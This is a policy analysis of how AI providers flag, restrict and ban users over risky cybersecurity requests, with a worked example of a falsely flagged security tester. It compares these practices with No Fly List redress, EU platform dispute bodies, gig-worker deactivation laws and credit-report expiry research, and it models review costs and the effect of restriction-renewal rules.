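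How much people learn varies a lot. Fisher (2019), in *Kashem v. Barr*, describes the letters that four of the original plaintiffs received. Three were fairly detailed, but the fourth gave only the government's concerns about "the nature and purpose" of the man's trip to Yemen in 2010. The appeals court still ruled for the government. It held that people are presumptively entitled to all the reasons, and that the government may withhold one only if it is classified, truly affects national security, and can't safely be summarized or shared with a cleared lawyer. The judges read the withheld material themselves and were satisfied. The ACLU, which represented the men, maintains in *Kashem et al. v. Barr et al* that the process denied them meaningful notice, evidence and a hearing, which seems right for the man with the one-sentence letter.

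GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) reports that US citizens and residents made 289 complaints concerning the watchlist between December 2021 and September 2023. The government removed 88 people (31%), moved 9 to a less restrictive part of the list, and found that it had mistaken another 21 for someone who was listed. It changed nothing for the other 171. Even officials reviewing their own list changed many entries, though they may have listed some of the 88 correctly and removed them when circumstances changed. The procedure for getting reasons looks much slower. Nine people on the No Fly List used it, and by the end of the period the government had downgraded one of them and still had eight cases open.

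A reviewer who sees everything may still lack the power to reverse the decision. A man named Khalid had to challenge his place on the No Fly List in an appeals court and his place on the wider watchlist in a district court (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The district court dismissed his watchlist claim because a win there would also have taken him off the No Fly List. Only the appeals court could do that, and it declined.

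Removal from the No Fly List may not end the dispute either. Yonas Fikre alleged that FBI agents had offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. The government took him off in 2016, while he was suing, and argued that the case was over. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let his suit continue, because the government had promised only not to relist him on the information it already had and might still relist him if he did the same things again. A year later another court revived the No Fly claims of Saadiq Long, an Air Force veteran whom the government had also removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Air Force Veteran’s Suit Over Watchlist Status Revived on Appeal* (2025). If OpenAI restored Ruth's account without explanation, she too could lose it again, since her next job will involve much the same requests.

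### Drivers and couriers removed by software

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected Uber's human review of driver deactivations as largely symbolic and ordered the company to explain the decisions. The same day, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain the "fraud probability score" it kept on its drivers, which is effectively a trust score. Both companies had argued for secrecy, and the court found that this didn't justify leaving the drivers without an explanation. But the drivers had sued in 2020, and Uber still hadn't fully complied by October 2023, when a lower court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

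Newer laws are meant to get workers an answer without a lawsuit. Seattle's deactivation ordinance, in force since January 2025, generally requires companies to give couriers and other app-based workers 14 days' notice, the reason for the deactivation, and the records behind the decision. When a worker challenges the decision, someone with the authority to reinstate them must answer within 14 days. The company can anonymise records to protect a customer who complained.

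The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member countries had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks.

These laws don't cover Ruth, who is OpenAI's customer rather than its worker. They also leave the first review to the company and rely on the worker seeing most of the evidence. That is reasonable when a courier is accused of stealing a meal, because he can't do much harm with the evidence.

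### Europe's dispute bodies for social media

The DSA's out-of-court dispute bodies are closer to what Ruth needs, because the reviewer works for neither side. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. The centre, which handles disputes with Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others, received over 24,000 disputes, about 12,400 of them eligible. It made 10,285 decisions and took 65 days on average. They came out like this:

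| Result | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and overturned the platform | 1,714 | 17% |
| Reviewed the content and upheld the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| Never received the content and found for the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |

Users nominally won 88% of these decisions, but only 59% of those in which the Appeals Centre Europe could see the content. The centre's first *Transparency Report* (2025) said that more than three-quarters of its decisions had overturned the platform's, a figure that presumably also includes default decisions.

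The centre had the most trouble reviewing account suspensions. It had more than 5,000 eligible cases but received the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those, but that figure is unreliable because the platforms effectively chose which cases it could review. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content, and others sent only the text of the user's profile. Some argued that a suspension for repeated violations falls outside the DSA's dispute rules. The centre rejects this argument, but an AI provider could easily make it about a restriction that builds up over many requests.

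Platforms differ widely in how often they follow these non-binding decisions. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several dispute bodies using data from 2025. At one of them, User Rights in Berlin, cases ended in line with its recommendation almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta's platforms. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system growing, although the Meta figure reflects poorly on it. In *Rights without reach* (2025), HateAid, a group that supports victims of online abuse, describes testing the system by filing reports, complaints and disputes, and says it found serious deficiencies.

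Platforms' internal appeals reverse far more decisions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports almost 50 million reversals in two years. That is about 30% of the decisions users contested, according to the European law journal eucrim. Companies can evidently correct many of their own mistakes through internal review, at least in decisions about posts.

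### What AI providers offer now

| Route | Who reviews | What the reviewer sees | Power to reverse | Time | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Fly List redress | Government officials, then a court | Full record | Yes | Often long | 31% of watchlist complaints led to removal |
| DSA dispute body, account suspensions | Outside experts | The last offending post, if the platform sends it | No, only a recommendation | 65 days on average for all disputes | 35% of the few reviewed |
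| OpenAI support ticket | Support staff | The user's message and perhaps account data | Not over Daybreak eligibility | Unclear | Unpublished |
| OpenAI appeal form | OpenAI | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unpublished |
| Anthropic appeal form | Its Safeguards team | Unclear | Yes | Unclear; one family reported waiting weeks | 10.6% of appeals in early 2026 |
| New application for verified access | The provider | The applicant's new evidence | Can grant access, but may leave old flags in place | Anthropic aims for two days | Unpublished |

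In every AI route, the company that flagged Ruth also decides whether the flag was right. A new application is the quickest route and lets her show someone new evidence, but it doesn't tell her whether the old flag was a mistake.

### An independent review with a secret record

A provider could combine the better parts of these systems. Suppose an outside body, which a regulator appoints, reviews restrictions at OpenAI:

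1. OpenAI restricts Ruth's account and tells her the category, cybersecurity. The notice links to a list of documents that can help in cybersecurity cases. Everyone gets the same list, so it reveals nothing about her record.
2. OpenAI saves a copy of everything it relied on, including the flagged requests, the conversations around them, any older flags and the rule that triggered the restriction.
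3. Ruth asks for a review and uploads her client's written permission. OpenAI has a week to read it and change its mind.
4. If OpenAI keeps the restriction, the outside reviewer reads the saved record on OpenAI's own system. The reviewer also calls the client to check that the letter is genuine and covers the website Ruth was testing.
5. The reviewer makes a binding decision within two weeks. If OpenAI hasn't supplied the record by then, Ruth gets her ordinary access back, and only the most dangerous capabilities stay closed until it does.
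6. Ruth receives one line: "Cybersecurity: restriction lifted." OpenAI receives the full reasons. It must restore her access and mark the old flags as resolved, so that they don't count against her next month.

The third step could settle many cases with little effort. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended because the platform reversed its decision at the start of the process, after seeing the user's explanation. The rate was over half at one platform and around 2% at another. The fifth step is there because a platform that ignores a DSA body loses the case but still keeps the account closed.

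The design still leaves Ruth answering an accusation she can't see. Suppose one of her scans reached a server that belongs to her client's hosting company. The client's letter doesn't cover that server. Ruth has an email from the hosting company agreeing to the scan, but she doesn't send it because nobody has told her it matters, and the reviewer upholds the restriction. A reviewer who could ask her for any other permissions from that week would probably solve this while revealing very little.

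The reviewer should be able to ask questions, and to release a reason when doing so wouldn't help an attacker. Most of the No Fly plaintiffs whose letters Fisher describes were told much more than a category and an outcome. A week of Ruth's prompts doesn't seem to need more secrecy than intelligence about a suspected terrorist.

### What the reviews would cost

Under the DSA, platforms pay for appeals. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2025) reports that the Appeals Centre planned to fund itself by charging social media companies for each case, while users paid nothing.

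Suppose a careful review of security work costs $400. Reviewing all 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 would cost about $160 million. If the outside body heard only appeals that Anthropic had already rejected, and 5% of those roughly 356,000 users appealed again, the reviews would cost about $7 million.

The European figures suggest that 5% is, if anything, too high. Platforms rejected roughly 115 million complaints in two years, and the dispute bodies received tens of thousands of cases, so probably fewer than one rejected complaint in a thousand reached them. The share could be higher for AI refusals, since someone who has lost a tool they work with will be more persistent than someone who has lost a comment, and the Appeals Centre says platforms do little to tell users that it exists. Sorting the cases also takes work. User Rights rejected 4,281 of the 8,749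 cases it received because they were inadmissible.

### Leaks

YouTube at first withheld its files from the Appeals Centre. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* quotes YouTube's explanation that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share user data. The two then signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube began sending content. The agreement apparently resolved the privacy objection, at least for social media posts.

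Exploit code and detection rules are more sensitive. Fisher cites a case in which sharing sensitive information with a small number of lawyers led to the disclosure of military secrets, so choosing reviewers carefully doesn't fully solve the problem. OpenAI could limit the damage from a leak by keeping the record on its own system and by showing the reviewer only the detection rule that Ruth triggered. If OpenAI keeps no copy of a customer's traffic, the reviewer would have to work from the customer's own logs.

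An attacker might also learn something from the outcomes of reviews, but little beyond what he could already find out by watching which accounts OpenAI restricts. If he knows that OpenAI restricts accounts at some number of requests between 1 and 100, he can find the number without any review, using about seven accounts and halving the range each time.

### Reviewers who defer to the provider

A reviewer who depends on OpenAI for money or information may agree with whatever it decides. The DSA bodies don't seem to have this problem, even though platforms pay their fees. Users choose which body hears their dispute, so a body that always backed the platforms would soon run out of cases. This could bias reviewers towards users instead, though the Appeals Centre upheld about two-thirds of the account suspensions it could examine. If a regulator appointed Ruth's reviewer, the reviewer would have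 neither incentive.

The standard the reviewer applies may matter more than who pays. In the earlier example of a good detector and rare attackers, only 9% of the flagged users were malicious. A reviewer who asked whether each flag was reasonable would uphold nearly all of them, much as the No Fly List's standard lets the government keep listing someone who is probably harmless. A reviewer who instead asked whether each user was probably an attacker would clear nearly everyone, including the 950 real attackers. A better test for security work, which Ruth could pass but most attackers couldn't, is whether confirmed permission explains the user's flagged requests.

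A regulator could also measure deference directly by planting cases. Its staff would open accounts, use some for authorised tests and others to imitate attacks, wait for OpenAI to restrict them, and then appeal. With 400 planted cases, it could estimate a reviewer's accuracy to within about three percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a reviewer who is right 95% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time, the level at which appeals stopped being worthwhile in the earlier calculation. OpenAI could run the same test on its own appeals staff now.

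## What a refusal costs and how long a bad mark should last

A borrower may have to go without a car if every lender rejects them. If OpenAI restricts Ruth, she can open a Claude account the same afternoon, so defenders of provider discretion think the comparison with credit exaggerates her loss. Supporters of credit-style rights reply that some people now organise their work around one company's model. Both descriptions fit some users, because refusals range from a slow answer to a lifetime ban.

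### From a delay to a permanent ban

This table lists the consequences from mildest to most severe. The order is a judgement, and a long enough delay could harm Ruth more than a short suspension.

| Consequence | What Ruth loses | What she could use instead | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time on each request | A faster, weaker model | No fixed date; new flags can extend it |
| Weaker model | Quality on hard tasks | A rival's best model | Varies |
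| No specialist model | Help with the riskiest security work | A standard model with its usual refusals | When a provider approves her |
| Temporary suspension | The affected models, or the whole account | A rival | After seven days on OpenAI's API; otherwise often unclear |
| Permanent ban | Her account and whatever she built in it | A rival, or a model she runs herself | No stated end |

OpenAI hasn't published how long its extra checks take. Someone who asks a few questions a day would hardly notice a 30-second delay. If Ruth's agent sends 200 requests one after another, the same delay on each adds 100 minutes to the job. In June 2026 she could have avoided the wait by choosing GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI exempted from the check.

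A weaker model would write Ruth's invoices well enough, but it might miss the flaw her client is paying her to find, and she might not realise. Her obvious substitute is a rival provider's best model. She could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and no provider could suspend her from using. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones. This may not matter much for routine testing, since Anthropic found that weaker models could match Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities that led to its suspension, but it would matter more for flaws that only the newest models can find.

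Specialist models have the worst substitutes. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, and even customers admitted to Daybreak Blue need separate approval to use its specialist models. Competition doesn't help Ruth much here, because both companies keep individuals out of their higher tiers. She might lose more work from a year without the model than from a week's suspension.

A suspension can also affect people who did nothing to cause it. If a developer hasn't tagged its users, OpenAI may cut off the whole organisation. Anthropic also puts organisations on hold for "unusual activity", and the hold covers members whose own accounts are in good standing, although they can request a review. At a firm with 40 staff, a seven-day hold can take away up to 200 working days of access in total. A temporary suspension may also last longer than the user expects. In *Appeal for lifting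 AG ToS ban*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports being told in April 2026 that his account would be back within 24 to 72 hours of his appeal, but he was still waiting after 90 hours.

A permanent ban can also make users lose what they have built. In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports losing their account in July 2026 after building AI agents in ChatGPT and demonstrating them to companies and colleagues. The user says the agents led several contacts to switch from Claude to ChatGPT. Outsiders can't check the story, but this type of loss is plausible. Although users can copy old conversations to a rival, they may have to rebuild an agent that depends on one company's product.

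Anthropic has reduced one of these harms by letting banned users log in and export their data without contacting the company, although it may limit what they can export, depending on the violation. This partly meets No AI Lockout's demand for data export.

Nobody seems to have measured how a ban affects someone's income, so it is hard to say how many users depend on one provider as much as the forum poster claims to. A ban might delay a freelancer by only an afternoon if she uses two models and keeps her files elsewhere, but someone whose clients use agents inside the banned account might lose those clients.

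### Whether a ban follows the user to a rival

Ruth's substitutes are only useful if the other providers accept her. The main channel between them is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities in models, dangerous capabilities, and threats, which may include "potential threat actors". The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members had shared such information and that the Forum planned to try sharing it with AI companies outside its membership.

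Members mostly share technical information, but the Forum's *Privacy Notice* also allows for some personal data, such as online identifiers, users' prompts and the times of suspected misuse. Members may use this data only for safety and security, which could presumably include deciding whom to restrict. The Forum sets no fixed period for keeping it. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data, but the Forum may decline, and Ruth would be unlikely to ask unless she suspected that it held data about her.

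Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Forum to detect competitors who harvest their models' answers. OpenAI has also said that it bans accounts and, "where appropriate", shares insights with partners, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. These known uses are very different from a blacklist of ordinary customers, and they don't show that a false cybersecurity flag at OpenAI would stop Ruth from joining Anthropic. If the Forum started giving members lists of banned users, the FCRA might apply.

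Ruth could also fail identity checks at both OpenAI and Anthropic without the companies sharing any information about her. Both use Persona for these checks, so if Persona can't read her passport for one company, it may well be unable to read it for the other.

### What credit bureaus have to forget

Under the U.S. Code, a credit bureau may not report most negative entries that are more than seven years old, or bankruptcies more than ten years old, but it may report criminal convictions indefinitely. For a debt that goes to a collector, the seven years begin 180 days after the borrower first fell behind, so selling the debt to a new collector shouldn't restart them.

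The limits have large exceptions. A bureau may still report old entries when someone seeks credit or life insurance of $150,000 or more, or a job paying at least $75,000. Congress last raised these amounts in 1996, so many ordinary mortgages now fall outside the protection.

Bureaus may keep old entries on file even after they expire, as the CFPB's *How long does negative information remain on my credit report?* explains. The limits also apply only to bureaus, not to lenders. Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, points out that a card company could apparently refuse someone over a 12-year-old bankruptcy that it had recorded itself. This matters a lot for the comparison because OpenAI's flags are its own records, like the bank's record of Ruth's missed payments, which Congress didn't require the bank to disregard.

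### What happened when the entries disappeared

Musto used Experian records to follow people who had gone bankrupt, including 44,353 with a bankruptcy on their reports in July 1994. Bankruptcies come off reports on a schedule set by the calendar, so he could separate the effect of removal from changes in people's lives by comparing people whose bankruptcy had been removed with those whose reports still showed one. Among those with the best scores before the removal, the average person overtook 19% of the general population within a year, and card limits rose by about $1,800. People with very low scores gained almost nothing, because they had many other bad marks.

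Musto then found that the gain in scores disappeared within about a year. By 18 months after the removal, scores were lower than the original ones had predicted, and these people later had more debt and more late payments. He called this "market efficiency in reverse". On his account, lenders who couldn't see the bankruptcy lent too much, and some borrowers got into trouble again.

This long-run result is weaker than the short-run one. For the later period, Musto compared past bankrupts with people who had no bankruptcy on file, and the two groups might have diverged anyway.

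Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019) had a better comparison in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, published in the Journal of Finance in 2020. Under Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code, people repay part of what they owe over several years, and the credit bureaus voluntarily remove the bankruptcy flag after seven years. Under Chapter 7, people give up some of their assets instead, and the flag stays for ten years. So at seven years, Chapter 13 filers lose the flag while Chapter 7 filers still have it. Dobbie and colleagues followed about 300,000 people in credit records and 3.5 million in tax records.

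Removing the flag immediately raised credit scores by 9 points, from an average of 594. Card limits averaged $2,784 before the removal. Three years after it, they were $1,328 higher than they would otherwise have been, and card balances were $781 higher. Dobbie and colleagues found no sign of the later harm that Musto reported.

Removing the flag had almost no effect on employment. The study ruled out a rise of more than 0.4 percentage points after three years. Yet prominent news stories after the 2008 financial crisis had described bad credit as a major obstacle to finding work. Stories about AI bans might exaggerate the typical harm in the same way.

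To see what lenders had lost, Dobbie and colleagues looked at people whose flags had recently vanished. The researchers could still see the old bankruptcies, but new lenders and employers couldn't:

| Outcome over the next three years | People with no bankruptcy | Difference for people with a hidden flag |
|---|---|---|
| Late on a credit card | 19.3% | 5.2 points higher |
| Late on a mortgage | 11.7% | 11.1 points higher |
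| Still in the same job | 35.2% | At most 0.9 points either way |

The credit comparisons adjust for people's earlier credit scores, and the job comparison adjusts for starting wage and industry. The flag still helped predict late payments when the bureaus removed it, so lenders lost useful information. Employers lost almost none, because the flag barely helped predict who would stay in a job.

A mark can therefore be worth keeping for one purpose and useless for another. OpenAI might be able to use a week of exploit requests to judge Ruth's next exploit request, but they are probably of little use in judging her next invoice. The extra checks could still delay both.

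Swedish evidence suggests a bad mark can do more damage in other settings. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, estimated that one more year of negative credit information cut employment by 3 percentage points and earnings by $1,000. Dobbie and colleagues think the effect differs because far fewer Swedes fall behind on their debts, so employers there take a default more seriously. If they are right, an AI flag could be especially damaging because so few users have one.

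### Who pays when a mark expires

Lenders who can no longer tell past defaulters from everyone else may become more cautious with people who never defaulted. Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) measured the effects of Chile deleting many borrowers' default records at once in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*. Borrowing rose 11.8% among people who now looked safer to lenders, fell 6.4% among those who now looked riskier, and fell 3.5% overall. Predicted risk rose most for poorer people who had never defaulted but had short borrowing histories.

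Something similar happened when US credit bureaus removed most public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports in 2017. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* found that people whose records were removed had card limits 6% higher a year later, and their card debt rose by as much. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from groups in which the records were common.

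Economists disagree about whether deleting bad credit records does more good than harm. Liberman and colleagues concluded that the Chilean deletion left borrowers and lenders worse off overall. In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) estimated that removing US bankruptcy flags helped past bankrupts substantially and did modest harm. The result presumably depends on how many records are deleted and how predictive they were.

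A general amnesty for AI accounts would probably hurt honest testers with new accounts. If OpenAI had to erase every cybersecurity flag after a week, it might trust only users with long records.

### How long AI providers remember

AI providers' restrictions can last anywhere from a week to indefinitely. OpenAI's API restrictions last seven days, but new flags could keep extending the account-level checks it described in June. OpenAI also warns that continued violations after a warning may lead to permanent deactivation.

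Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a date after which a banned user may return. Some other restrictions end when the user completes a required step. In Italy, for example, OpenAI disables the accounts of users who haven't verified their age within 60 days, and restores the accounts once they do.

A bankruptcy drops off a credit report after ten years even if the person never wins a dispute, but an AI user who is wrongly banned and loses an appeal may never get back in. Suppose a provider wrongly banned 2% of the legitimate specialists on its service each year. After ten years it would have shut out 18% of them, and after twenty years 33%. If bans expired after seven years, the share would level off at about 13%.

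Letting bans expire would also readmit attackers. In the earlier example, the provider restricted 999 legitimate users and 90 attackers, and restricting an attacker prevented $40,000 of damage on average. If a ban costs each legitimate user $400, readmitting everyone gains about $400,000, but the damage from ten returning attackers would cancel that out. If a ban costs each legitimate user $4,000, readmitting everyone is worthwhile even if all 90 attackers resume. How long a ban should last therefore depends on how much it costs an innocent user and how many attackers would come back, and providers have published neither figure.

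### When new flags keep renewing a short restriction

A seven-day limit can leave Ruth restricted much of the time, because she does the same kind of work every week and can be flagged repeatedly. Suppose any flag restricts an account for seven days, counting the day of the flag, and each new flag restarts the period. If the provider has a probability q of falsely flagging Ruth on any given day, independently of other days, the chance that she has had no flag that day or in the previous six is (1 − q)^7. She is therefore restricted 1 − (1 − q)^7 of the time, which is 13% if q is 2% and 52% if q is 10%.

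Other rules give very different results:

| Rule | Time restricted if q = 2% | Time restricted if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One flag restricts for 3 days | 6% | 27% |
| One flag restricts for 7 days | 13% | 52% |
| One flag restricts for 30 days | 45% | 96% |
| Restricted while there are two flagged days in the past 7 | Under 1% | 15% |

The real trigger rules are unpublished, so these figures illustrate how renewal works but don't estimate anyone's actual experience. OpenAI's account checks responded to "a high volume" of risky requests, which sounds closer to the last row than to a rule that acts on a single flag. A suspension that stops all requests can't renew itself, because Ruth can't trigger new flags while locked out. Under a seven-day rule of that kind, she would be restricted about 44% of the time at q = 10%.

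Flags probably aren't independent either, because Ruth gets them in clusters when she has a job. If she is flagged on three consecutive days every month, she is still flagged on 10% of days, but she is restricted for nine days out of 30 instead of about 16. Unfortunately, those nine days start just as she begins a test.

Shortening the period would help her less than clearing the false flags. At q = 10%, cutting it from seven days to three would reduce her restricted time from 52% to 27%. If OpenAI instead accepted her client's permission as soon as she sent it, and that removed four out of five of her false flags before they took effect, q would fall to 2% and her restricted time to 13%, with the seven-day rule unchanged for everyone else.
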